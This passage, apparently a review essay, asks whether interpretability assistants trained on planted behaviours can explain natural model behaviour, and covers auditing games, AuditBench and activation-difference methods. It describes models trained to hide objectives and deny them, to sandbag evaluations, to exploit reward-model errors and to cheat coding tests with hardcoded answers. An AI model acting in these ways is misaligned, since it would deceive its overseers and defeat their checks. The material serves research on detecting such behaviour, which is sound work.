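# Does interpretability skill learned on planted or checkable cases carry over to natural, open-ended ones?

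## What is being transferred, and between which kinds of question

An interpretability assistant is a language model that answers questions about what a model does and why. The model it studies, called the target model, can be another system or the assistant itself, and the assistant may work from text alone or use tools that read the target's internals. Researchers mostly train and test such assistants on cases they have prepared. For example, they might fine-tune an ordinary model (train it further on a chosen set of examples) until it pursues some odd objective, then ask the assistant to find that objective. An assistant that gets good at this might then be asked why an ordinary model keeps misstating what a short piece of code does. Nobody inserted that mistake, so there is no hidden objective to find and no record of the right answer. It isn't obvious that practice on the prepared cases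 helps at all with this second kind of question.

The prepared cases involve planted behaviour, meaning that researchers deliberately put the behaviour or its cause in the model. The misread code is an example of natural behaviour, which arises in ordinary training.

### Why training needs an answer key

Training adjusts a network's weights to make good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely, so it needs a way to tell them apart. Ordinary fine-tuning uses example answers, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards uses an automatic check of each answer to set the reward. Neither is usually available for explanations of natural behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

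*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to distrust the obvious substitute for checkable answers, which is to have a person or a second model reward the explanations that sound right. One popular way to explain a part of a network is to collect the texts that activate it most and describe what they have in common. This method yields plausible descriptions even for internal directions that someone picked arbitrarily. In one study the paper cites, annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same direction depending on which dataset the texts came from. An assistant trained on such judgements would presumably learn to sound plausible. There may not even be a single right answer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms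 have an objective ground truth.

People most want help with the cases that have no answer key. Karvonen and colleagues point to the system cards (the reports a developer publishes alongside a model) for two Anthropic models, where interpretability tools are used to address questions such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested but never wrote so. No other method can settle that. They respond by building a proxy, a set of questions with known answers and the same structure as the real ones, and treating failure on it as a bad sign for the harder cases. They concede that the proxy is useful only to the extent that it covers the factors people use the tools to find.

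### Where known answers come from

Fine-tuning is the most common source of answer keys. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have an unwanted or unusual behaviour so that they can study it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from one Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and then trained the models not to confess. The answer key is the description of the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) and *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) both found a weakness in this kind of key, which is that how easily a tool can read a planted behaviour depends heavily on the training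 recipe.

Planting something in the prompt takes less work and doesn't change the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. Because a model can see a hint and ignore it, they also run the model without the cue to check whether the cue changed its answer. The cues set aside for training flipped the answers of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, on 35% of general-knowledge questions, and the cues kept for testing flipped 16%, so an assistant that always attributed the answer to the cue would be wrong on most of these questions.

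Researchers can also build the whole network from a known program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (*Tracr*, 2023) wrote a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and each step of that computation has a known location in the compiled network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on such networks as a minimum requirement for a method, well short of full validation.

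Compiled weights are mostly zeros and look nothing like learned ones, which is one reason for caution. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. A circuit is the set of components that carries out a task. During training, they swapped internal values between inputs and pushed the network to respond to each swap as the intended circuit would. They also penalised any effect on the answer from components outside the circuit.

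Making a compiled network more realistic can make its answer key less reliable. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network to make it more realistic, it still sorted almost perfectly, but it encoded each item's target position differently, and the original program no longer described it exactly.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language-model agents 84 of the InterpBench circuits. For each component, the agent chose one of five role labels and described what the component did. The best agent got 79% of the labels right. Two model judges graded the descriptions against a key derived from the source program, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The researchers then applied the same procedure to an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model,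 where the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from a single circuit that an earlier paper had already described, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recall published findings about natural circuits.

The remaining source of answer keys, the counterfactual edit, requires no planting. The researcher changes one part of a prompt and runs the model again to see whether its behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses to a real user's prompt, find something odd in them, edit the prompt and sample 30 more. If the odd behaviour nearly disappears, the edited feature mattered. This gives an answer key for natural behaviour, but only for questions of the form "would this edit change that behaviour?"

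### Planted or natural, checkable or open-ended

A question is checkable if an answer key or an experiment can score the answer. An open-ended question, such as "why did the model do that?", has a full answer that no available test can confirm. The behaviour being studied can also be either planted or natural, so there are four kinds of case.

| | Checkable question | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|
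| **Planted behaviour** | The prompt mentions that a professor favours answer B, and the model answers B. Would it still answer B without the remark? | Researchers have trained a secret loyalty into a model. What is the model hiding? |
| **Natural behaviour** | An ordinary model misstates what a function returns. Would renaming the function's parameters stop the error? | Why does the model misstate what the function returns? |

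An assistant's skill can transfer down the table without transferring across it. Karvonen and colleagues cover both bottom cells in a single investigation, which produces yes/no claims about particular edits and a written account of the causes. They score assistants only on the measured results of the edits. The written accounts are often compelling, but they expect many of them to be partly wrong or to miss something important, so they don't treat them as ground truth.

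A question can also be open-ended and still have a checkable answer. Sheshadri and colleagues have an investigator agent (a language model that runs an audit by itself) end with ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and a model-based classifier passes the audit if any of the ten is right. In the cue setting, Karvonen and colleagues ask a model "why did you answer X?" and count the explanation as correct if it gives the cue as the reason exactly when the cue changed the answer.

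Even in the top right cell, where the question is open, the answer key covers only what the researchers planted. An audit with nine wrong predictions and one right one passes, as does an explanation that correctly names the cue and then adds two invented reasons. A passing grade therefore falls far short of showing that the answer is complete.

How much checkable questions differ from open-ended ones is disputed. On one view, an assistant could become excellent at predicting the effects of edits and still explain badly, because a checkable question only requires judging a proposed cause, while a "why" question also requires coming up with one. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can produce a roughly correct hypothesis for almost any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, and that the hard part is picking the right one. If so, skill at checkable questions is most of what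 is needed to answer an open one. This is mainly an expectation, though, and it fits behaviours with one clean cause better than behaviours with several that interact.

### A tool that transfers and an assistant that transfers

"This works beyond planted cases" can mean either that a tool researchers validated on planted behaviour also helps interpret natural behaviour, or that an assistant trained on planted behaviour has itself become better at interpreting natural behaviour.

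The tools at issue mostly read activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that splits an activation into a few active features, each of which can have a label such as "legal language". To test a tool, a researcher keeps the investigator the same and adds or removes the tool. The difference in performance is the tool's uplift. To test whether training transfers, the researcher instead keeps the tools and questions the same and compares the assistant before and after training.

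Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a planted objective because fine-tuning left an unusually strong trace of it, which would not be evidence about whether an assistant can learn a general skill from such cases. An assistant might also learn a lot about how models behave even if all its activation tools remain useless. Karvonen and colleagues test the two claims in separate experiments, and the results diverge.

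Some systems fall under both headings. An activation oracle is a language model trained on activations to answer questions about them in words, and other agents use it as a tool. Its answers can improve without helping the agent that consults it. Sheshadri and colleagues observed a similar "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that found the right evidence when tested alone often failed to help their investigator agent.

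### Measuring what carries over

Many of the experiments ask for a probability, for instance the probability that a certain edit will change a certain behaviour, and score the answers by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen false one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}})$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is useful here because plain accuracy depends on where a model draws the line between yes and no. A model that says yes to everything is right half the time on a balanced test, yet its underlying probabilities may still rank the true cases higher. Training that merely teaches it to say no more often will raise its accuracy and leave its AUROC where it was.

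Measuring transfer means comparing two gains, each the trained assistant's score minus the untrained assistant's score. One is the gain on held-out cases of the new kind, and the other is the gain on fresh cases that resemble the training data. In an invented example, an assistant trains on planted objectives. Its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.90 on new planted objectives, a gain of 0.30, and from 0.70 to 0.76 on natural behaviours, a gain of 0.06. About a fifth of the improvement has carried over. Reporting only the final 0.76 would credit training with competence that the assistant mostly had beforehand. The gain of 0.06 is also not enough by itself, because it doesn't show what proportion of the improvement carried over. If the gain on planted cases had been 0.07, the same 0.06 would mean that nearly all of a small improvement had carried over.

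I̶t̶

 matters, too, how hard each setting is. Some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without running it, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the best achievable score on their natural cases is therefore unknown. A small gain could mean that the skill didn't carry over, or that there was little left to gain.

How much "held-out" cases differ from the training cases also varies widely. Hase and Potts train on six kinds of cue and test on six others, which shows whether a model has learned more than the wording of particular hints. But both sets are planted cues in multiple-choice questions, so success on the unseen cues doesn't establish that the skill carries over to odd behaviour in real conversations, which is much further from the training cases.

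Hase and Potts's training improved predictions of a model's answers by 35 points in the cue setting and by 2 points on more general variations of benchmark questions. They applied their method to each setting separately, so the difference between these gains does not measure transfer, though it is easily mistaken for it. They also scored the settings differently, using a balance of hits and correct rejections for cues and plain accuracy for the general questions. The 2-point gain came from training on the general questions themselves, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in those broader questions and would persist even if transfer were perfect.

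## Auditing games: finding a behaviour that was put there on purpose

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides a behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The investigators face an open question, much as in a real audit, but the first group knows the answer and can check their findings against it. Anthropic ran an early version in 2025 with teams of people. A year later, AuditBench replaced the people with AI agents, so its researchers could run the game thousands of times and compare tools.

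### A hidden objective and four teams

The model in the first game had learned to do whatever it was told reward models favour. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and its scores guide a chatbot's training. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 systematic errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors that the researchers introduced only at test time.

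The answer key depends on this spread to untrained behaviours. Putting chocolate in an omelette has nothing in common with the other 51 behaviours except that, according to the documents, reward models rate all of them highly. So when the model did something on the list that nobody had trained it to do, the researchers could be fairly confident that it was aiming for a high score. Most planted cases have an answer key that covers only what the model does, but this one also covered the reason. At first the model readily disclosed that it was aiming for a high score, so the researchers also trained it not to.

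Four teams then investigated the model blind, with differing access to it and to a sample of its training data. After exploring freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list other things the model did for the same reason. The second task is a good test of an explanation, because a team that has found the right cause should be able to say what else it leads to. Three of the four teams blamed errors in reward models and identified the 52 behaviours.

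Auditors found many oddities by talking to the model. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, and when they began its reply with the opening of a pretend private scratchpad, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the list of behaviours in the documents or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. The only team without access to the training data was also the only one that failed. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that became active and the training texts that activated them most.

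Anthropic at first took the sparse autoencoder's success as a sign that it had extracted knowledge the model was withholding. In an unblinded follow-up study of eight auditing techniques, the researchers tried a much simpler method, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When they searched the training data with the same sentence about concerning behaviours, it found the documents equally well. The autoencoder did better when they started from the omelette recipe. Semantic search returned only more recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

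This second result is more relevant to "why" questions because it ties a particular output to a cause. However, the cause was a distinct topic, and the model had just been trained on many documents about it, which probably helped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that what is wrong with a real model may not be fully explained by any small portion of its training data.

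People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic therefore gave it to an investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

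### AuditBench and its investigator

Testing a tool on one model doesn't show whether it works in general. AuditBench has 56 target models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training the model not to admit to them. One way of planting a behaviour is transcript training, in which the model learns from 3,000 conversations where an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other is document training, in which it learns from 40,000 documents reporting that a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaves that way. During the audit, a standing instruction tells every target that it is PRISM-4.

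Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training in secrecy, document-trained models named their behaviour about 51% of the time on prompts designed to draw out an admission, compared with about 9% for transcript-trained models. To reduce these admissions, the researchers rewrote the revealing replies and used them in a second round of training. Half of the models were trained to imitate the rewritten replies (supervised training). The other half were trained with KTO, which also uses the original admissions as examples of what to avoid, and these models revealed less than the supervised ones.

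The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most configurations it has one more tool. It keeps a research log and a file on each suspected behaviour, and is instructed to test each suspicion by changing one element of the prompt at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it cuts its list to ten predictions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades with instructions to reject anything vague. Sheshadri and colleagues repeat this 16 times for every pairing of target and tool configuration, and measure each tool's uplift over chat alone.

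Three of the tools get text out of the target in different ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes what a user might say next. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another model generates 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results in a batch.

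| What the agent had besides chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three methods, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools involves looking inside the network. Among the tools that do, steering made audits considerably worse. It adds a fixed pattern to the target's activations, in this case one meant to make the target more honest. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations midway through the network into the words they would predict, gave little benefit overall. Activation oracles, which have recovered secrets that other models were trained to keep, were among the better internal tools but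 still did worse than the scaffolded methods.

### The planting method changes the ranking

Success rates differed greatly between kinds of target. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, and in 82.6% when the secrecy training was KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on transcript-trained models must have been only about 31%. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's strange behaviour tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. The tool suits this method of planting a behaviour, but an ordinary model's bad habits aren't usually described in thousands of its training documents.

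The effect of internal tools depended just as much on how the target model was trained. On document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same secrecy training, and they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on the KTO models. On the hardest targets, which combined transcript training with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

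One of the best results for sparse autoencoders involves a document-trained model that argues against specific AI regulations. Using chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With an autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it found the behaviour in 8. The count was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had adjusted their tools on 12 targets, including this one, and all 12 had supervised secrecy training. That choice could partly explain why the tools did poorly on KTO models, but it can't explain why they also helped so little on transcript-trained models with supervised training.

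Szablewski and colleagues point out that the targets were also not matched for how strongly they show their behaviour. A model that flatters in every reply is easier to catch than one that flatters occasionally, whatever the tool. But when they matched the strength in their own experiments, they still found large differences between training methods, so strength probably isn't the full explanation.

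### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool outside the full investigation. They ran it on fixed prompts, then either asked a model for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour based on the output, or had a judge who knew the answer decide whether the output pointed towards it. Tools that passed these tests often didn't improve the agent's performance, and the transcripts suggest several causes for this tool-to-agent gap.

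In two thirds of the audits that offered a plain text-completion tool, the agent never used it. Agents with this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposes. Both versions sample the target in the same way, so most of the benefit must come from the scaffold generating a large and varied set of inputs that the agent wouldn't have tried.

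A tool can also draw the agent away from what it would otherwise have found. The agent spotted a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 when it had Petri's summaries to read. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents working alone almost never raised. The summaries did help with a model that defers to users who are wrong, where success rose from 17 audits to 41. More worryingly, honesty steering made targets falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these false leads.

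The remaining cause is that agents fail to get from the evidence to the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Agents failed in the same way without any internal tool. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but agents attributed this to sycophancy.

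Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Karvonen and colleagues expect coming up with the hypothesis to be the easier part. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Karvonen and colleagues already have an odd behaviour and want to find its cause, while an AuditBench agent has to work out which of all possible behaviours the target has. Haiku 4.5 is also a weak investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues allow that the gap may narrow as agents improve. If so, the gap partly reflects the limits of one agent, and the rankings in the table may not hold for a better one.

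### Knowing that something is there

An AuditBench agent has an advantage over anyone auditing an ordinary model, because it is told that researchers inserted a specific misaligned behaviour into the target. Each prompt to continue repeats that there is one to find, so an agent that has found nothing knows to keep looking. The instructions also list what doesn't count, including ordinary refusals and garbled text. Wrong predictions carry no penalty, so the agent has little reason to withhold a guess.

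False alarms matter a great deal in a real audit. Suppose that 10 models in 100 hide something serious, and that an auditor catches 6 of them but also flags 27 of the 90 clean ones. Only 6 of the 33 alarms would be correct. AuditBench can estimate the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its targets have something planted in them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included five target models, two that deliberately underperformed on tests and three that were harmless. In the first phase, the auditors judged only one of the five correctly: they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the other two. The opposing team had given the targets distracting habits, so this false-alarm rate isn't typical. The result does show how much harder auditing becomes when "nothing is wrong" is a possible answer. Sheshadri and colleagues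 told every agent that a behaviour was present, so their experiments can't separate how much this helped from how much the tools helped.

### How much success in a game is worth

The best argument for auditing games is that they expose mistakes that would otherwise look like discoveries, such as taking a steered model's confession to a hidden goal at face value. In AuditBench, the researchers knew what had been planted, so they could see that such confessions were often false. Knowing the answer also let Anthropic see that plain semantic search would have found the incriminating documents just as well as the sparse autoencoder. Because agents can restart from the same position, researchers can compare tools over many attempts, which they could not do with a handful of human teams.

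Auditing games are also practice for real audits. Anthropic tested another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, on models with ten planted behaviours, and it found seven. Anthropic then used the agent in the alignment assessment of Claude 4, where it found behaviours described in the system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that nobody had planted. So an agent that can find planted behaviours can find at least some natural ones. However, this is evidence only about noticing odd conversations. A person still had to review the many transcripts the agent produced, and there is no count of the natural behaviours it missed.

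Success rates in these games are a poor guide to how well the same methods would explain natural behaviour, for several reasons. AuditBench started from a short description of each behaviour and trained a model to fit it, so a short correct answer was bound to exist. A natural habit may have no such summary. Planting a behaviour may also leave traces in the activations that ordinary training doesn't, a worry that Sheshadri and colleagues share. And auditors in AuditBench have to find only what the target does. With the model that misstates what a function returns, the behaviour is already visible and the open question is why it happens. Auditors in the earlier Anthropic game did have to explain why, but that game had one target and one cause.

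The target models in these games were trained to avoid being caught, while a model that goes wrong by accident usually hasn't been trained to hide it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their models may be harder to detect than these accidental cases. It is therefore hard to say whether success rates in the games overstate or understate success on natural behaviour, which is one reason to test tools on natural behaviour directly. Karvonen and colleagues did this and found no uplift from interpretability tools.

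AuditBench produced one behaviour that nobody intended. Some early versions of the KTO models didn't stop at the end of a reply but went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the 11,060 investigation transcripts they scanned, almost always with a KTO model as the target. They traced it to a bug that had put user messages among the training examples of good replies. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts, which is strong evidence that the bug was the cause. The investigator agents got no credit for running into this behaviour, because they were scored only on the planted one.

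## Why planted behaviours can be easier to read than natural ones

In AuditBench, how much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The tools may be detecting traces that the planting method left in the network rather than the behaviour itself. Two research groups have studied this possibility with model diffing, comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed. One group found that a simple subtraction often exposes the subject of a model's fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to that subject. The other planted the same behaviours in seven ways and found that some versions were far easier to read than others.

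### Subtracting the original model from the fine-tuned one

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 model organisms built on seven open models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six were trained on one kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and misbehaved more generally as a result. Another six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

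The researchers took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and ran them through both the original model and the fine-tuned one. At each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they recorded the activations halfway through each network. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{orig}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

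Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the list of numbers that a model computes at position $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Subtracting removes whatever both models compute about the text, and averaging removes anything specific to one sample. This leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the input. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles questions about cakes, the shift on random web text should be close to zero.

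They used the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope to turn the shift into words. In its last step, a language model rescales its final activation and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. These scores become the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens applies this last step to activations from an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. Applied to $\bar{\delta}_j$, it lists the tokens the shift promotes. It tends to work less well in early layers, because the network represents information differently there than at the end.

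Patchscope uses the network itself to translate the shift into tokens. The researchers wrote a prompt in which each token is followed by an arrow and the same token again, so that the natural continuation is to repeat whatever comes next. They then inserted a scaled copy of the shift at the last position and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the underlying model.

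They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations at every position as it generated text. An automatic search found the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee", and a steered model with false baking beliefs began explaining how to bake a cake. Steered replies were much closer in meaning to the fine-tuning data than unsteered replies.

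### How much this helped an investigator

Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A grader with the correct answer scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject, and higher scores required details such as particular false facts.

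| What the agent had | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered replies, 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Token lists and steered replies, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with only the readings than with 50 chances to question the models. The advantage remained when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used different graders.

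The two columns measure different things, though. In one of the cake cases, the agent described a model trained on technical culinary instruction, emphasising scientific cooking terms, and scored 3. That describes the training documents well, but it leaves out that the model gives wrong baking advice, which is what someone worried about the model would want to know. The agent can identify the subject from the trace very reliably, but the behaviour much less reliably.

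### Why fine-tuning leaves a trace

Their explanation is overfitting, where a model adapts to peculiarities of its training data at the expense of everything else. If all 40,000 documents are about baking cakes, the model can improve its predictions a little by always favouring cakes, whatever the context. Ordinary training would discourage this habit, because most text isn't about cakes. But in narrow fine-tuning, as Cloud and Slocum explain in *narrow finetuning is different* (2025), the training score covers only the narrow data, so it puts no direct pressure on how the model behaves elsewhere.

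Minder and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the shift and measuring how well the model then predicted text. At every position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the original model, and left the rest alone:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

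$P$ picks out the component along the shift, and $I - P$ picks out everything else. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse on its fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary text. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. A Gemma model also got worse on the fine-tuning documents, but it didn't improve on ordinary text. Its activations had moved so far from the original model's that replacing them along almost any direction did some damage, which makes the lack of improvement hard to interpret.

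Natural behaviours mostly arise in broad training, so it matters whether broad training leaves a similar trace. When the researchers applied the method to ordinary chat tuning, which teaches a model to be a general assistant, they found little or nothing. Adapting vision-language models to a particular domain, which is narrower training, left weaker but partly readable traces. The researchers also compared some organisms with the model from before chat tuning, so the difference included everything chat tuning had changed as well as the planted facts. The agent did about as well as before, so a small amount of recent narrow training had left a stronger mark than all the earlier chat tuning.

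So the method would probably do little to explain why an ordinary model misstates what a function returns. If that mistake came from broad training, there may be no constant shift towards it that the subtraction could reveal.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If the trace comes from every training document sharing a subject, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer rose above 2 for any of the three models.

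But mixing sometimes weakened the planted belief too. In the Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the model also lost some of its acceptance of the false facts. The trade-off was milder in the other two models. Training on fewer documents about the false fact also weakened both the trace and the belief. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from making the training more realistic and how much from planting less of the behaviour. To separate these effects, researchers need models that show a behaviour equally strongly after different kinds of training.

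### The same behaviour from seven recipes

For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. The suite has 61 model organisms made with seven training methods, plus 96 more models that learned a behaviour by imitating another model.

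Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model. The model learns from example conversations, from documents that describe the behaviour indirectly, or from pairs of replies in which the better one shows the behaviour. Training on pairs, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Each of the three kinds of data is used both on its own and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, puts the planted data into the model's original training.

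To hold strength constant, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates on prompts about the relevant subject. On 435 test prompts, the OLMo models expressed the cake facts in roughly 30% of replies, the Italian preference in about 12%, and the submarine habit in about 77%. OLMo mentions submarines in 21% of such replies without any planting. Nearly every model was within 6 percentage points of its integrated counterpart, except that the document-trained cake models were slightly weaker.

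The researchers also checked whether replies to unrelated prompts gave away the planted behaviour. The models showed it in only 0.14% of such replies on average. A language model that read ordinary replies to unrelated prompts, without any tools, could rarely guess what was planted. It guessed moderately well for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

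### What the tools could read

Even when the behaviours were about equally strong, some were much easier to read than others. The clearest example is the logit lens result for the submarine habit. The researchers subtracted activations as Minder and colleagues had done, but on chat data, then applied the lens and added up the probabilities of relevant words among the top 100. At OLMo's last layer, this total averaged 69% for a model trained on undiluted example conversations and 3% for the integrated model, even though the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often (in 80.5% of its replies, compared with 75.2%).

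Activation oracles showed a similarly large gap between trained organisms and integrated models. The oracles received activation differences from prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, with generic requests to describe them. Another model, which was not given the answer, guessed the behaviour from 250 of these descriptions at a time. Its guesses were right about 41% of the time on average for the trained organisms and about 11% for the integrated models.

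For steering, Szablewski and colleagues added the activation difference while the model answered unrelated prompts, then asked a model to guess the behaviour from the steered and unsteered replies. Here too the results varied widely between recipes. The best layer also varied. The Italian-food difference worked better in the middle of OLMo, and the submarine difference worked better near the end. An auditor who doesn't know what is planted wouldn't know which layer to choose.

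Sparse autoencoders did worst. The researchers used a ready-made autoencoder for Gemma and measured what share of the features strengthened by fine-tuning had labels related to the planted behaviour. To estimate how often such labels would appear by chance, they also scored each model for a behaviour it didn't have. On general prompts, only one of 12 models scored above this baseline, and only slightly (6.2% of features against 5.7%). On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models scored above it, but choosing those prompts requires already knowing the behaviour's general subject. The test used one autoencoder at one layer of a small model, so it is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

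Which recipe produced the easiest models to read depended on the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the underlying model. Even for the same behaviour, it mattered how the researchers wrote the training examples. Submarine models trained on wholly synthetic conversations were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted real ones. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in comparison, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain these results. However, the researchers ran that check only on the cake models, which were already hard to read.

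Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make the behaviour harder to read either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it made the behaviour substantially harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, perhaps partly because these models were matched on how strongly they showed the behaviour. To express the cake facts equally often, the model trained on preference pairs needed 13,504 examples with mixing and 2,688 without. Half of the mixed examples were unrelated, so it still saw about two and a half times as many planted examples. If mixing works partly by weakening the behaviour, training on more planted examples to restore its strength could bring the trace back. The two groups also used different training data in very different amounts, so this is only one possible explanation.

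### Planting a behaviour in the original training

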